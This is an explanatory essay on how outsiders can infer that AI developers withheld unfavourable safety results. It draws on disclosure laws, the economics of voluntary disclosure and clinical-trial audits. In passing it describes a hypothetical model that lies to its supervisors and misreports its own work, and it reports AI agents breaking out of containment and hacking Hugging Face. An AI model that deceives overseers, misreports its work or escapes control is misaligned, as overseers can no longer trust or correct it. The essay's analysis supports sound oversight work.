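# How outsiders can infer what AI developers chose not to publish

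## What developers publish and what counts as withheld

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and often afterwards. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others look for unwanted conduct, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model, or check whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. The company owns the results and decides which to share, within limits that lawmakers have only recently begun to set.

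If a report contains no bad news, outsiders may not be able to tell whether there was none or the company left it out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". Journalists, researchers and regulators have nonetheless worked out in some cases that a company was withholding an unfavourable result. Medical researchers faced the same difficulty with drug trials, and could sometimes check their inferences against the hidden data.

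### The documents and who controls them

The main document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card, though the two names once meant different things. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, traces the model card to a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. They proposed a structured sheet giving a model's intended uses, measured performance, data and caveats. A system card was meant to cover the whole product, including the setting in which people use it.

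NTIA found that model cards at the time were voluntary and very uneven. Meta's card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, to the percentage point, while its card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of public data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training method. The agency complained that such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns." A reader cannot tell whether a passage is thin because an executive decided to withhold details or because of something about the system.

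The unevenness has lasted, at least among models that anyone can download. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had fields specific to safety. The researchers also counted safety-related keywords and found that the counts varied with the developer, while a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Keywords are a crude measure, and the survey cannot show that anyone left out a bad result. But it suggests that a developer's habits shape its cards, so a thin card is weak evidence of anything if the company's cards are always thin.

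A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do when a result crosses a threshold. It is useful to outsiders because they can check the system card against its promises. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary developer, with headings for monitoring, outside assessors, reports on each model and who is responsible for what. METR is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do without human help and reviews developers' safety evidence.

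Developers publish risk reports periodically, not with each release. In a risk report, a developer makes its case for how much risk its models pose, including models used only inside the company, which outsiders can't test. Developers' staff also write research papers, which may describe a failure in far more detail than any card, sometimes months later. After something goes wrong, a developer may publish an incident notice, often as a blog post.

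The developer controls the text of all of these. It also has considerable influence over what others write from private evidence. Apart from METR, the most important third-party evaluator here is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests leading models, sometimes before release. Both evaluators largely depend on developers agreeing to give them access to anything unreleased. Such access usually rests on individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues describe, and developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches the first at best. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, which they judge not yet feasible.

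### What the law now requires

Publishing research papers remains voluntary, but California has set the strictest requirement so far for publishing the other documents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information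 is enough.

Developers can lawfully leave much out of that summary. It only has to cover the assessments that the company's own framework calls for, and a risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The summary can therefore omit a finding that a model flatters its users or gives individuals bad medical advice. It also doesn't have to cover a model that never leaves the company, because the duty to report begins when a developer makes the model available to others. For risks from internal use, a large developer sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

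Incident reports go to the same office within 15 days of discovery and carry the same exemption. From 2027 the public will get an anonymised, aggregated digest each year. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Most of the categories involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face in 2026, state officials said the event did not meet the threshold.

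SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That wording could plausibly cover a report that misleads by omission.

The European Union requires developers to disclose far more to the regulator and less to the public. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. A code of practice describes these duties in more detail, and companies may sign it or show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

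The code's safety chapter, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a signatory to give the European Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim version. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explains how the company ran and scored the tests. It also includes at least five inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, drawn at random so that the company can't choose the most reassuring ones. Only national security law can justify redactions. The company must publish only a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards from that version. The company must report serious incidents to the authorities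 within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but the code sets no deadline for telling anyone else.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened complaint and whistleblower channels (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Voluntary disclosures can still reach regulators before official reports do. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

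New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reports that the law goes further by requiring an independent auditor to examine a developer's safety practices every year. The federal government has opposed this kind of state regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) presents the Californian model as one in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check it. Ziosi adds that the state must still ensure it receives enough information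 about serious incidents.

### What counts as a withheld negative finding

A withheld negative finding is a result unfavourable to a developer's model or safeguards that the developer knows about but has not published. The result must also be unknown to the public.

Suppose a company tests whether its new model lies to its supervisors. The model lies in 30 of 200 scenarios, and staff who read the transcripts agree on the count. If the company then publishes a system card that includes nothing on the subject, it is withholding a negative finding.

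Now suppose the company ran out of time and dropped the test. It then has no result to withhold. If its safety framework promised the test, readers can fairly criticize the company for a lack of diligence and a broken promise, but nobody can conclude from the missing test alone that the model lies.

Or suppose the company ran the scenarios but nobody has read the transcripts yet, or staff suspect that ambiguous instructions in the test caused the apparent lies. The company has the data but does not yet know what they mean. The boundary between known and not yet known is hard to fix, because a company can leave an awkward result "under investigation" for as long as it likes. A workable rule is to treat a result as known once the people responsible for the test accept that it reflects how the model behaves.

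In another variant, the card softens the finding by saying the model was "occasionally inaccurate" in its accounts of its own work. The public gets a weak form of the finding, and critics can dispute the wording, which they couldn't do if the card had omitted the finding entirely. But the developer still hasn't published the 15% rate, so the finding is only partly disclosed.

In this definition, "unfavourable" means unfavourable to safety, so even a high score can be unfavourable. Strong performance on a hacking test, for example, worries safety reviewers but appeals to some customers, so a company's motive to hide it is less obvious than its motive to hide evidence that its model is deceptive. "Public" excludes regulators, so a result that a company has given in full to the AI Office, but to nobody else, still counts as withheld, even though the company has acted lawfully. Calling a result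 "withheld" describes where the information is and does not imply wrongdoing.

### Legitimate reasons for silence

Companies often have good reasons to withhold information, and outsiders have to allow for them when they infer anything from a gap. The most serious reason is that some details would help people who want to cause harm, such as an account of how a model helped to plan the production of a pathogen, or the exact wording that defeats a filter. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists public safety, cybersecurity and national security among the permitted grounds for redaction.

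Protecting trade secrets is another permitted reason to withhold information. Test results can reveal how a company trains its models, for instance when a comparison of two versions shows which technique worked. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want much more scrutiny than exists today, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. Publication can also expose personal data, since transcripts may come from real users and an incident may have identifiable victims.

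The reason least familiar to outsiders is contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, so if a company publishes its test questions with the answers, later models may learn them. A good score will then reflect memory instead of ability or good conduct. The EU code's glossary, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists keeping test data out of training as one mark of a valid evaluation. One method it mentions is the canary string, a distinctive piece of text placed in test files so that developers can find and exclude them.

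These reasons mostly justify withholding details. A company can usually state a failure rate without publishing the questions, the transcripts or the recipe. The clearest exception is a weakness it has not yet fixed, because even the overall result would show attackers where to look. SB 53 also requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something was removed if the developer complies. But the law requires only summaries of results, and a developer can leave a result out of a summary without redacting anything.

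### The kinds of evidence

Outsiders can draw on several kinds of evidence, some more direct than others. The least direct is silence, when a developer could have reported a reassuring number and did not. Statistical patterns are slightly more informative, such as published scores that fall just short of a danger threshold more often than chance would predict. Gaps between documents point to a specific missing item, such as a test that a framework promises but the system card gives no result for, or a measure that the previous card included and the new one drops. Independent researchers who re-test a released model may reproduce an unreported failure, though this does not prove that the developer had seen it. Current and former staff may remember the withheld result and describe it. Outside reviewers with private access may have read it but be free to tell the public only that the company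 removed something from their report. The most direct evidence is the company's internal records, which come out through leaks, legally required filings, or discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

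## When silence is evidence: the theory of voluntary disclosure

In the early 1980s, economists began to work out what people can infer from silence, mostly by studying buyers and sellers. They asked whether sellers can gain by not mentioning product faults they know about. Under ideal conditions they cannot, and much of the later theory explains why real sellers often stay quiet anyway.

### Why silence should unravel

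Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six. Buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, so the seller does best to state the true number.

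*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, illustrates the argument with student grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The others average 2.9, so an employer will assume 2.9 for anyone who is silent. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 now gains by revealing their grades. When they do, the average among the silent drops to 2.45, and students above 2.45 start to disclose. The next average is about 2.2, and the process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

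Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by acting differently, the buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

If AI developers behaved as this theory predicts, outsiders would have little to investigate. The company whose model deceives its supervisors least often would publish the rate. The company with the next-lowest rate would then publish too, so that outsiders didn't assume its rate was higher, and so on. Outsiders could infer that a company that stayed silent had the highest rate.

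The result needs strong assumptions. Statements must be true, buyers must be able to check them at no cost, and disclosure must cost the seller nothing. Buyers must also think through the seller's motives and, above all, know that the seller has the information. In Grossman's model, for example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom concedes that the salesman model assumes even more, since the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested making the number of data points uncertain, but did not explore that case.

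Milgrom also considered a buyer who can only take in a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a buyer who knows how many facts exist infers that the rest are no better. A system card with ten good results is therefore much more reassuring if the company ran ten tests than if it ran 100, and readers often don't know how many it ran.

### Hiding among the uninformed

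Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, when disclosing it would move the share price without harming the business. Smith's slides give the paper's best-known explanation, which is that investors may not know whether a manager has any news, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for uninformed ones. Because uninformed firms are average on the whole, investors value a silent firm with bad news more highly than they would if they knew the news.

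Some unravelling still takes place. Senders disclose any result above a cut-off T and hide the rest, where

T = [pμ + (1 − p)F(T)m(T)] / [p + (1 − p)F(T)]

Here p is the probability that the sender has no information, μ is the average of all possible results, F(T) is the share of results below the cut-off, and m(T) is the average of those results. The right-hand side is the result a sensible audience expects when the sender is silent, averaging over senders who know nothing and senders who are hiding something. A sender whose result is exactly at the cut-off does equally well by disclosing it or staying silent.

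Suppose that a fifth of Smith's students have no grades yet and cannot prove it. The formula then gives a cut-off of about 2.62. Of the students who do have grades, 31% stay silent, and they make up a little over half of all silent students. If only one student in 20 has no grades, the cut-off falls to about 2.37. In both cases employers are right about silent students on average, but they are unfair to those without grades, whom they treat as 2.62 or 2.37 students when their real average is 3.0. Outsiders would likewise be wrong to suspect a developer of hiding a bad test result if it never ran the test.

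Later models vary what evidence the sender can have and how much of it the sender can show. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that in several of them, unravelling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it lacks evidence. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that as investors become more likely to learn whether a firm has received information, the cut-off falls and the firm discloses more of its bad news. So if outsiders can find out which tests a company has run, they can interpret its silence better, and the company has less reason to stay silent.

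In these models, whether a sender is informed is a matter of chance, but a developer chooses which tests to run. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who can privately choose what to learn before communicating. A company that fears a bad result may never run the test. It then has no finding to withhold, but its readers are no better off than if it had withheld one.

### When disclosure is costly

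Disclosure costs also stop the unravelling, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed at about the same time. In Smith's version, a sender discloses only if doing so raises the audience's valuation by at least the cost of disclosure. If revealing a grade costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, everyone below 2.6 keeps quiet, and employers correctly assume that the silent students average 2.3. A student with 2.5 would gain only 0.2 by disclosing, which is less than the cost. Silence in this model always indicates a poor grade, because every student has a grade and employers know it.

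In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine the two explanations. In their theory each firm has its own cost of disclosure, which outsiders cannot observe, and a firm with no information is one whose cost is infinite. They also show that a cost need not produce any silence, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, outsiders judge silence so harshly that even firms with poor news will disclose despite the cost. Fitting the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they estimated that costs were high on average and varied widely between firms. The forecasts also contained a good deal of bad news, which models with a fixed cost rule out.

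The drawbacks of disclosure also vary for AI developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that companies could provoke rivals into racing them by revealing how much computing power they devote to internal AI research. A company might withhold that figure even if it reflected well on its safety. The paper also predicts that developers will be reluctant to share stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards, in which case they would be withholding the result because it is bad. An outsider can't tell these motives apart from the omission alone, but can ask how serious the drawbacks of publishing would have been even if the result were good. A missing failure rate is more suspicious than a missing transcript because publishing a rate would have smaller drawbacks.

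### How sceptical people are in practice

Unravelling also depends on an audience that draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from one to five and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders, who could not lie, earned more when the guess was high, while receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, every sender with a two or higher should show the number, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess one.

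Senders disclosed high numbers but withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were too trusting. For example, if senders hide every 1 and every 2, the hidden numbers average 1.5, but a receiver who infers nothing from the silence will guess 3, the average of all five numbers.

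Dye's argument doesn't justify these receivers' trust, because every sender had a number and the receivers knew it. They underestimated how bad the hidden numbers were. Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of system cards are in much the same situation, since they seldom learn afterwards what a card left out. The experiment was a laboratory game with small stakes, so it can't show how far regulators or specialist journalists make the same mistake, but it suggests that a sender can benefit from silence even when everyone knows the sender is informed.

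### A worked example

How much suspicion a particular silence deserves depends on a few probabilities. Take an invented case. There is an 80% chance that a company ran a certain safety test. If it did, there is a 30% chance that the result was bad. Companies publish 95% of good results on this test and 50% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 such companies, one would expect:

| | Companies | Publish | Stay silent |
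|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no test | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Good result | 560 | 532 | 28 |
| Bad result | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 652 | 348 |

Before looking at what a company has published, an outsider should put the probability of a bad result at 24%. If the company is silent, it is one of the 348 in the last column, of which 120 have a bad result, so the probability rises to about 34%. The increase is small because most silent companies have nothing to report.

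Now suppose the outsider learns that the company did run the test, perhaps because the company had committed to it in its safety framework and confirmed doing it. The first row no longer applies. The starting probability is now 30%, and silence raises it to 120 out of 148, or about 81%.

Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which here is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a developer withheld a finding than if it did not. A developer that withholds a finding is silent about it by definition, so for silence it is more useful to compare companies that have a bad result with companies that don't. Half of the companies with a bad result are silent, as are 30% of the others (228 out of 760), so the ratio is about 1.7. If the outsider knows that the company ran the test, the figures are 50% and 5%, and the ratio is 10. Multiplying the starting odds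 by the ratio gives the new odds, so 30 to 70 odds of a bad result become 300 to 70, which is a probability of 81% again.

Proof that a company ran a test is more useful to an outsider investigating a gap than any amount of suspicion about the result. Suppose the outsider is certain that any model would fail the test but doesn't know whether the company ran it. Of the 1,000 companies, 800 now have a bad result, and 400 of those are silent, as are the 200 that ran no test. The probability of a bad result given silence is therefore 67%, well short of 81%. It is also lower than the 80% the outsider started with, because companies that ran no test are always silent, while companies with a bad result are silent only half the time.

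The 81% depends heavily on the assumption that companies publish nearly all their good results. If they published only 60% of them, silence after a known test would raise the probability of a bad result from 30% to just 35%. So a gap in a system card means little if the company's cards always leave out a lot. Nobody knows AI developers' true publication rates, so outsiders can use the calculation to compare one silence with another, but not to get precise probabilities.

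### Where developers depart from the models

Grossman deliberately assumed that buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, because that gives the seller the strongest reason to hide a fault. AI developers, however, release models repeatedly to the same customers, watched by the same regulators. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay. Such a reputation changes what outsiders can infer from silence. If the company in the example published 90% of its bad results instead of 50%, silence would lower the probability of a bad result from 24% to about 10%, provided nobody knew whether it had run the test. But a company could earn a reputation for candour by admitting minor faults and then rely on it when it has something serious to hide.

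In the basic models, everyone agrees on which news is good. But AI developers also have several audiences, who disagree about whether a high hacking score is good news, and rivals can learn from the score too. Smith describes models in which a firm withholds good news because it would draw competitors into the market, and a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which firms may disclose only middling results. Missing hacking scores could therefore be unusually high or unusually low.

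Some audiences have only a few possible responses. A hospital either adopts a model or doesn't, so a company gains nothing from telling it about a result that wouldn't change that decision. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses how such limited choices can stop the unravelling and let senders group some results together.

A legal duty to disclose makes withholding riskier but doesn't stop it. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms under such a duty still weigh the penalties for being caught against what they gain by withholding. California's law therefore gives developers more reason to disclose catastrophic risks, but hardly changes their incentives for other findings.

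The basic models also allow only one decision about one piece of news. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to disclose something must also consider what news may arrive later. A developer that expects to fix a fault within a month has a reason to wait and announce the fault and the fix together. On release day, outsiders can't tell its silence from that of a developer that never intends to publish.

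## What clinical trials teach: audits of switched and missing outcomes

Researchers usually have to record publicly what a drug trial will measure before it starts, so anyone can later compare that list with the published article and see what is missing. For some trials, regulators' files and court documents have also revealed the missing results, so other researchers could check how often they were unfavorable. Outsiders can use the same procedure on AI developers' safety reports, but they rarely see the missing results afterwards.

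### Fixing the outcomes in advance

A clinical trial usually assigns patients at random to different treatments and then compares the groups on measurements called outcomes, such as deaths, pain scores or side effects. Researchers name one or a few primary outcomes, which they will mainly use to judge the treatment, and often a dozen or more secondary ones.

Researchers have to choose a trial's primary outcome before seeing the data, or chance will mislead them. By convention, a difference between groups is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If researchers test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Researchers who pick their primary outcome afterwards can present a significant one as the purpose of the trial, and readers can't tell unless they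 have the original list of outcomes.

That list appears in the trial's protocol and in its registry entry. The protocol is the full plan of the trial, which an ethics committee normally approves. The registry entry is a shorter, dated summary in a public database such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, which keeps earlier versions when researchers edit an entry. According to *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), registration became common because the editors of leading medical journals announced in 2005 that they would not consider unregistered trials. *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols* reports that leading journals also began to require protocols between 2009 and 2011.

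Outcome switching means reporting different measures from those named in advance without disclosing the change. Researchers may change their planned outcomes, but under CONSORT, a reporting guideline that 585 journals endorse, they should report every planned outcome and declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

### How an audit works

COMPare was an Oxford University project that audited all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, a researcher first looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one with a log of changes that let them work out the original outcomes. If neither was public, the researcher used the last entry in the registry's archive from before the trial's start date.

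The researcher copied every outcome from that document onto a data sheet, then searched the article and its appendices for each one. The wording could differ, but the measure and the time of measurement had to match. The researcher noted primary outcomes that the article reported as secondary, and vice versa, and recorded any outcome that was not in the plan as new. If the authors had declared a change, the auditors counted the outcome as correctly reported, without judging the reason. A second researcher checked the sheet, and a senior academic repeated the whole extraction. Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess.

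One of the trials, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tested a drug combination for hepatitis C. Its planned outcomes included the share of patients with no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The article gave a result for "week 4", but this was the fourth week of a 12-week treatment, so the auditors marked the planned outcome as missing. The researchers had also planned to measure the virus for up to eight weeks during treatment, but the article gave results only for weeks two and four. A hurried reader could easily have missed both discrepancies, and the journal's editors later misread the first.

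### What COMPare found

The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journal a correction letter about each. Goldacre and colleagues give these figures by journal:

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 | 5 |
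| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 55% | 58 | 23 |

The rows for *Annals* and the *BMJ* are based on very few trials. Across all five journals, 13 trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome altogether. The articles also contained 365 new outcomes not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

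All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers, but they did not publish most of the team's letters. The *New England Journal* told the team that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. *JAMA* objected that the letters were repetitive and lacked detail. The team rewrote its later letters to address this, but *JAMA* published none of those either. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted, and by then many readers had presumably finished with the original article.

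### The objections

Many editors and trialists (the researchers who run trials) thought the audit unfair. The *Annals* editors argued that plans are often imperfect and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The COMPare team accepted every change to a plan that authors declared, but authors had declared only 14% of the outcomes they added.

Editors at *Annals* also called registry entries vague, outdated or wrong, and said they relied mainly on protocols. The auditors preferred protocols too, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public one from before the trial. According to one of those articles, the protocol was available on request. When the auditors requested it, the manufacturer, Gilead, replied that it was confidential, and *Annals* then corrected the statement. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* cited lack of space, but the number of unplanned outcomes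 in their articles makes that explanation hard to accept.

Trialists replied to 20 of the 23 published letters, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies in a companion paper. One team, which had compared treatments for high blood pressure, said it had fixed its outcomes before anyone could see which patients had received which drug. If so, the results cannot have influenced the choice. The auditors answered that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after a trial begins, even an innocent one. Readers who don't know about a change can't check its timing, and this trial's registry entries and protocol gave conflicting lists of outcomes.

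Another team complained that COMPare exaggerated the problem by counting each time point as a separate outcome. This way of counting is consistent with CONSORT, since researchers who measure something six times could report only the best result. But it does inflate the totals. Of the 25 undeclared outcomes COMPare counted in all three *BMJ* trials, 21 were in this team's trial, and the team had reported its results at every time point it measured.

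The auditors made few known errors. The *New England Journal* sent journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of the hepatitis C trial, and raised three more about another trial. Goldacre and colleagues answered all nine, and in several cases the editors had plainly misread the plan or the audit. The team did learn from trialists' comments that it had wrongly marked two outcomes as unreported, because the articles mentioned them only in the text and in different terms. That is two known errors in 756 discrepancies, or 0.26%. The true rate could be higher, since this count includes only mistakes that someone noticed and complained about.

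*Annals* also objected, more importantly, that its own review had found nothing that would change the interpretation of the trials. COMPare could not refute this because it had not investigated whether the interpretations would change. Its letters deliberately avoided the authors' motives and any possible harm to patients. The audit could show that authors had broken a reporting rule but not that the missing results were bad.

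### Whether the missing outcomes were unfavourable

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) had earlier looked for that connection, using the protocols of 274 randomised trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995. Researchers never started, never finished or never published 172 of these trials. The other 102 produced 122 articles and had 3,736 outcomes in total.

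Of the 82 trials with an identifiable primary outcome, 51 (62%) had added, dropped or changed at least one, and none of their articles mentioned an amendment. Chan and colleagues compared each article with the latest version of the protocol that the ethics committee held, so formal amendments can't explain the discrepancies. Incomplete protocols contributed to some of them, however. In four of the ten trials where an outcome of unspecified rank became primary, the protocol had not named a primary outcome.

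The team also asked the trialists whether they had left any outcomes unpublished. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, but the protocols and articles showed that all 42 had. Chan and colleagues then sent out lists of the missing outcomes and asked for explanations, which they received for 24 trials. The most common reasons for omitting measures of benefit were that the result was not statistically significant, that the journal lacked space and that the outcome was not clinically important. Some of the 42 may have misunderstood the question or, several years after the trial, forgotten the outcomes. Either way, a trialist's denial was almost no evidence that every outcome had been published.

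The changes to primary outcomes varied in direction. They favoured statistically significant results in 16 of the 51 trials and non-significant results in 14, were mixed in 11, and the researchers could not tell in the other ten. Later audits don't show a strong tilt either. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* summarises an audit of 152 surgical trials that found discrepancies in 75. The discrepancies favoured significant results in 21 of those 75 trials.

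Chan and colleagues did find a pattern when they looked at all outcomes, not only primary ones. For a treatment's benefits, the odds of being fully reported were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for non-significant ones. The paper illustrates this with articles that fully report 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of non-significant ones. Non-significant outcomes would then be incompletely reported 50% of the time and significant ones 29% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. For harms, the odds ratio was higher, at 4.7. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* reports odds ratios from 2.2 to 4.7 across four such studies.

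These ratios are an imperfect measure of whether authors hid bad news. Chan and colleagues did not record which treatment a significant result favoured, and a significant difference in side effects may well be bad news for a new drug. Authors may have preferred results that gave them something to say. The trial authors also withheld so much information about unreported outcomes that Chan and colleagues had to leave many of those outcomes out of the calculation. Finding out what was missing required the unreported results themselves.

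### Checking against regulators' files

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all the trials they intend to use to support their application. They submit the protocols beforehand and the results of the planned analyses afterwards, along with raw data that the agency's statisticians can analyse themselves. The FDA's reviews therefore list trials that were never published in a journal, and its reviewers judge each trial by its original primary outcome.

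*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used these reviews to examine 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies or their researchers had published 37 of those. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, three were published as such, 11 were published as if they were positive, and 22 were not published. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The published articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data showed, although each drug still did better than a placebo in those data.

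Of the 23 missing trials, 22 had disappointing results. Overall, 61% of the disappointing trials (22 of 36) went unpublished, compared with under 3% of the positive ones (1 of 38), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 23. For these drugs, an outsider who knew that a trial had taken place but couldn't find it in the journals had very strong evidence of a bad result, because nearly every good result was published. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them.

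Switched outcomes also hid bad results in this group. In the 11 trials that were published as positive, the planned primary outcome had failed. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave more prominence to another result.

Knowing which results are missing also lets researchers test more indirect ways of detecting the gap. A funnel plot, for example, sets each trial's result against its size, and it can look lopsided if small, disappointing trials are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew such plots from the published antidepressant data and found no visible sign of missing trials for any of the 12 drugs, although the results of 23 trials were missing.

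The problem extends beyond antidepressants. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* mentions discrepancies in trials of the weight-loss drug orlistat. It also describes a comparison of published and unpublished data on reboxetine, another antidepressant, in which the published data overstated the drug's benefit over a placebo by up to 115%.

### Checking against a company's own documents

Regulators' files contain results but little about why a company published some and not others. The clearest evidence on that comes from lawsuits over gabapentin, which Parke-Davis and later Pfizer sold as Neurontin. The FDA first approved it for epilepsy. Doctors could prescribe it for other conditions, but the company generally could not advertise those uses, so favourable journal articles were commercially valuable. Health insurers and consumers sued Pfizer for fraudulent marketing and obtained internal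 protocols, research reports and emails through discovery.

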